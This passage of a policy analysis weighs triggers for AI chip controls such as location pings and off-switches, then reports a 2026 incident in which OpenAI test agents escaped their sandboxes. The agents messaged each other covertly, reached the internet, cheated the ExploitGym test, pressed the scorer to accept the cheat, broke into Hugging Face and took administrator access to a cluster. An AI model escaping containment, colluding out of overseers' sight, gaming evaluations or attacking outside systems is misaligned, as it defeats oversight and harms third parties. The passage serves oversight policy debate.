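If a control takes two years to reach enough chips, officials have to commit to it two years before they need it. Karnofsky describes a similar "buffer" for AI models, in which the developer acts once tests suggest that a dangerous ability is relatively near, without waiting until it is clearly present.

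If the problem is growing steadily, the trigger should be

threshold today = N ÷ g^t,

where N is the level at which the control is needed, g is the problem's yearly growth factor and t is the lead time in years. Suppose officials want a control working by the time 100,000 chips a year go missing, and the number doubles each year.

| Control | Assumed lead time | Missing chips a year that should trigger it |
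|---|---|---|
| Pings on chips that can already sign | 1 year | 50,000 |
| Off-switch, with the design finished and tested | 3.3 years | About 10,000 |
| Off-switch, starting from nothing | 5.8 years | About 1,800 |

Without a finished design, officials would have to commit to off-switches when only 1,800 chips a year were missing. That is less than 0.1% of two million exports, which is hard to distinguish from clerical errors. Nobody could know at that point that the number would keep doubling. If research had already produced a tested design, officials could wait for better evidence and commit only when 10,000 chips a year were missing, or 0.5% of exports, the threshold suggested for the first condition.

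Transformer describes a 2024 proposal for a policy blueprint that would match possible future conditions, including demonstrated harms, with responses. Demonstrated harm is easier to agree on than a forecast, but it is also the last sign to appear. It can work as a trigger for a software check that officials can switch on within months. A control that takes years to put in place would need an earlier trigger, such as a growing number of chips that stop responding and are never found.

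### Smuggled chips, rented chips and a cap on training

Smuggling probably meets the first condition already, although no audit has measured the share of chips missing. At two million exports a year, 0.5% would be 10,000 chips. Megaspeed alone had about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, though it bought them over more than a year. Pings would also have good coverage, since more than 90% of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 had hardware that could sign a reply, according to Epoch AI's figures.

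Testing is the main gap. The trial suggested earlier, in which surprise inspections follow pings, could supply much of the missing evidence at little risk. Off-switches are much further from meeting the conditions because they also fall short on those concerning cheaper measures and control of the keys.

Renting also meets the first condition in spirit, since the ByteDance arrangement alone reportedly involves 36,000 Blackwell chips. But a location check can't prevent any of the loss from renting, so s is zero and no loss, however large, would justify the check on those grounds. An off-switch would add little, because once BIS had the records to identify a barred customer's chips, it could have the operator close the account, which Ansari says cloud companies can already do.

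Renting would also reduce the benefit of using pings against smuggling. If half the buyers who could no longer get smuggled chips rented equivalent ones, pings would prevent 15% of the loss instead of 30%. In the example, the benefit would fall to $150 million, still about twice the total of cost and harm.

A demonstrated violation of a treaty cap on training can't be the trigger for deployment, because nobody can violate the cap before the treaty exists. Waiting until the treaty is signed would also be too late for some mechanisms, since Ansari finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments might establish the ability to jointly halt dangerous AI work before they need it. That is a weak argument for putting off-switches into chips now, since the United States and China haven't agreed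 on a cap, let alone on who could stop a chip.

The start of formal talks on verification could be a practical trigger for building monitoring devices, because it would come before any signature and both governments would know when it had happened. The devices would have to meet a much higher testing standard than those used against smuggling, because a state could easily pay $20,000 per chip. Ansari favours agreements between two states before a wider treaty, and a simple calculation supports this order. If each state independently has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that both ratify is about 90%, compared with about 10% for all 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty before it takes effect.

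### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were working in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet and mostly from one another.

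OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped through flaws they found in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They used the service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, and they looked for answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

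The agents ran on OpenAI's research systems and used outside machines remotely, so nobody had to move a chip and custody was never in doubt. A register, a location check and an inspection could all have shown that every chip was where it belonged, and signed measurements could have shown that all the firmware was genuine.

OpenAI could also stop the runs without special hardware. The delay came because OpenAI did not recognise what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. The dates below come from the blog post and OpenAI's technical report.

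| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test, but those on call advised that stopping it was not required |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI took the compromised service offline, added protections and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
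| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test and discover the link to Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reported the related models shut down, then found and stopped one more version |

If a regulator had been issuing daily licences for OpenAI's chips, it would have had to refuse renewal by about 10 July to prevent the break-in. Even the leaders responsible for OpenAI's security response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating, so the regulator would almost certainly have renewed the licences.

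A better case for hardware comes from 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Agents with that much control might one day block attempts to stop them through software. An emergency stop outside their reach, such as the circuit Forzani tested, could then be valuable. But the operator could use it without a chip register, a location check or a foreign licensing authority. OpenAI would still have needed to know which chips were running the model it found on 29 July, unless it was willing to stop every chip.

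A government that had promised to switch on custody controls "after a serious AI incident" would have had to do so that summer, even though those controls would have prevented almost none of the loss from the incident.

Monitoring the agents would probably have helped more. OpenAI has a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on this test. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It reached this conclusion after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, so the system might have done worse at the time.

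OpenAI has since adopted a fairly good activation condition. When the monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule has a measure, a judge and a deadline, and OpenAI says it is clarifying who can approve a restart. But OpenAI's own employees are the judges, and the company could drop the rule, as Anthropic dropped its pledge.

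Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also proposed putting the duty on the company that runs the AI. Lawfare reports that they unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. OpenAI could already stop the test, so the reporting requirement might have changed more than the shutdown requirement, if it had covered what the internal team saw in late May.
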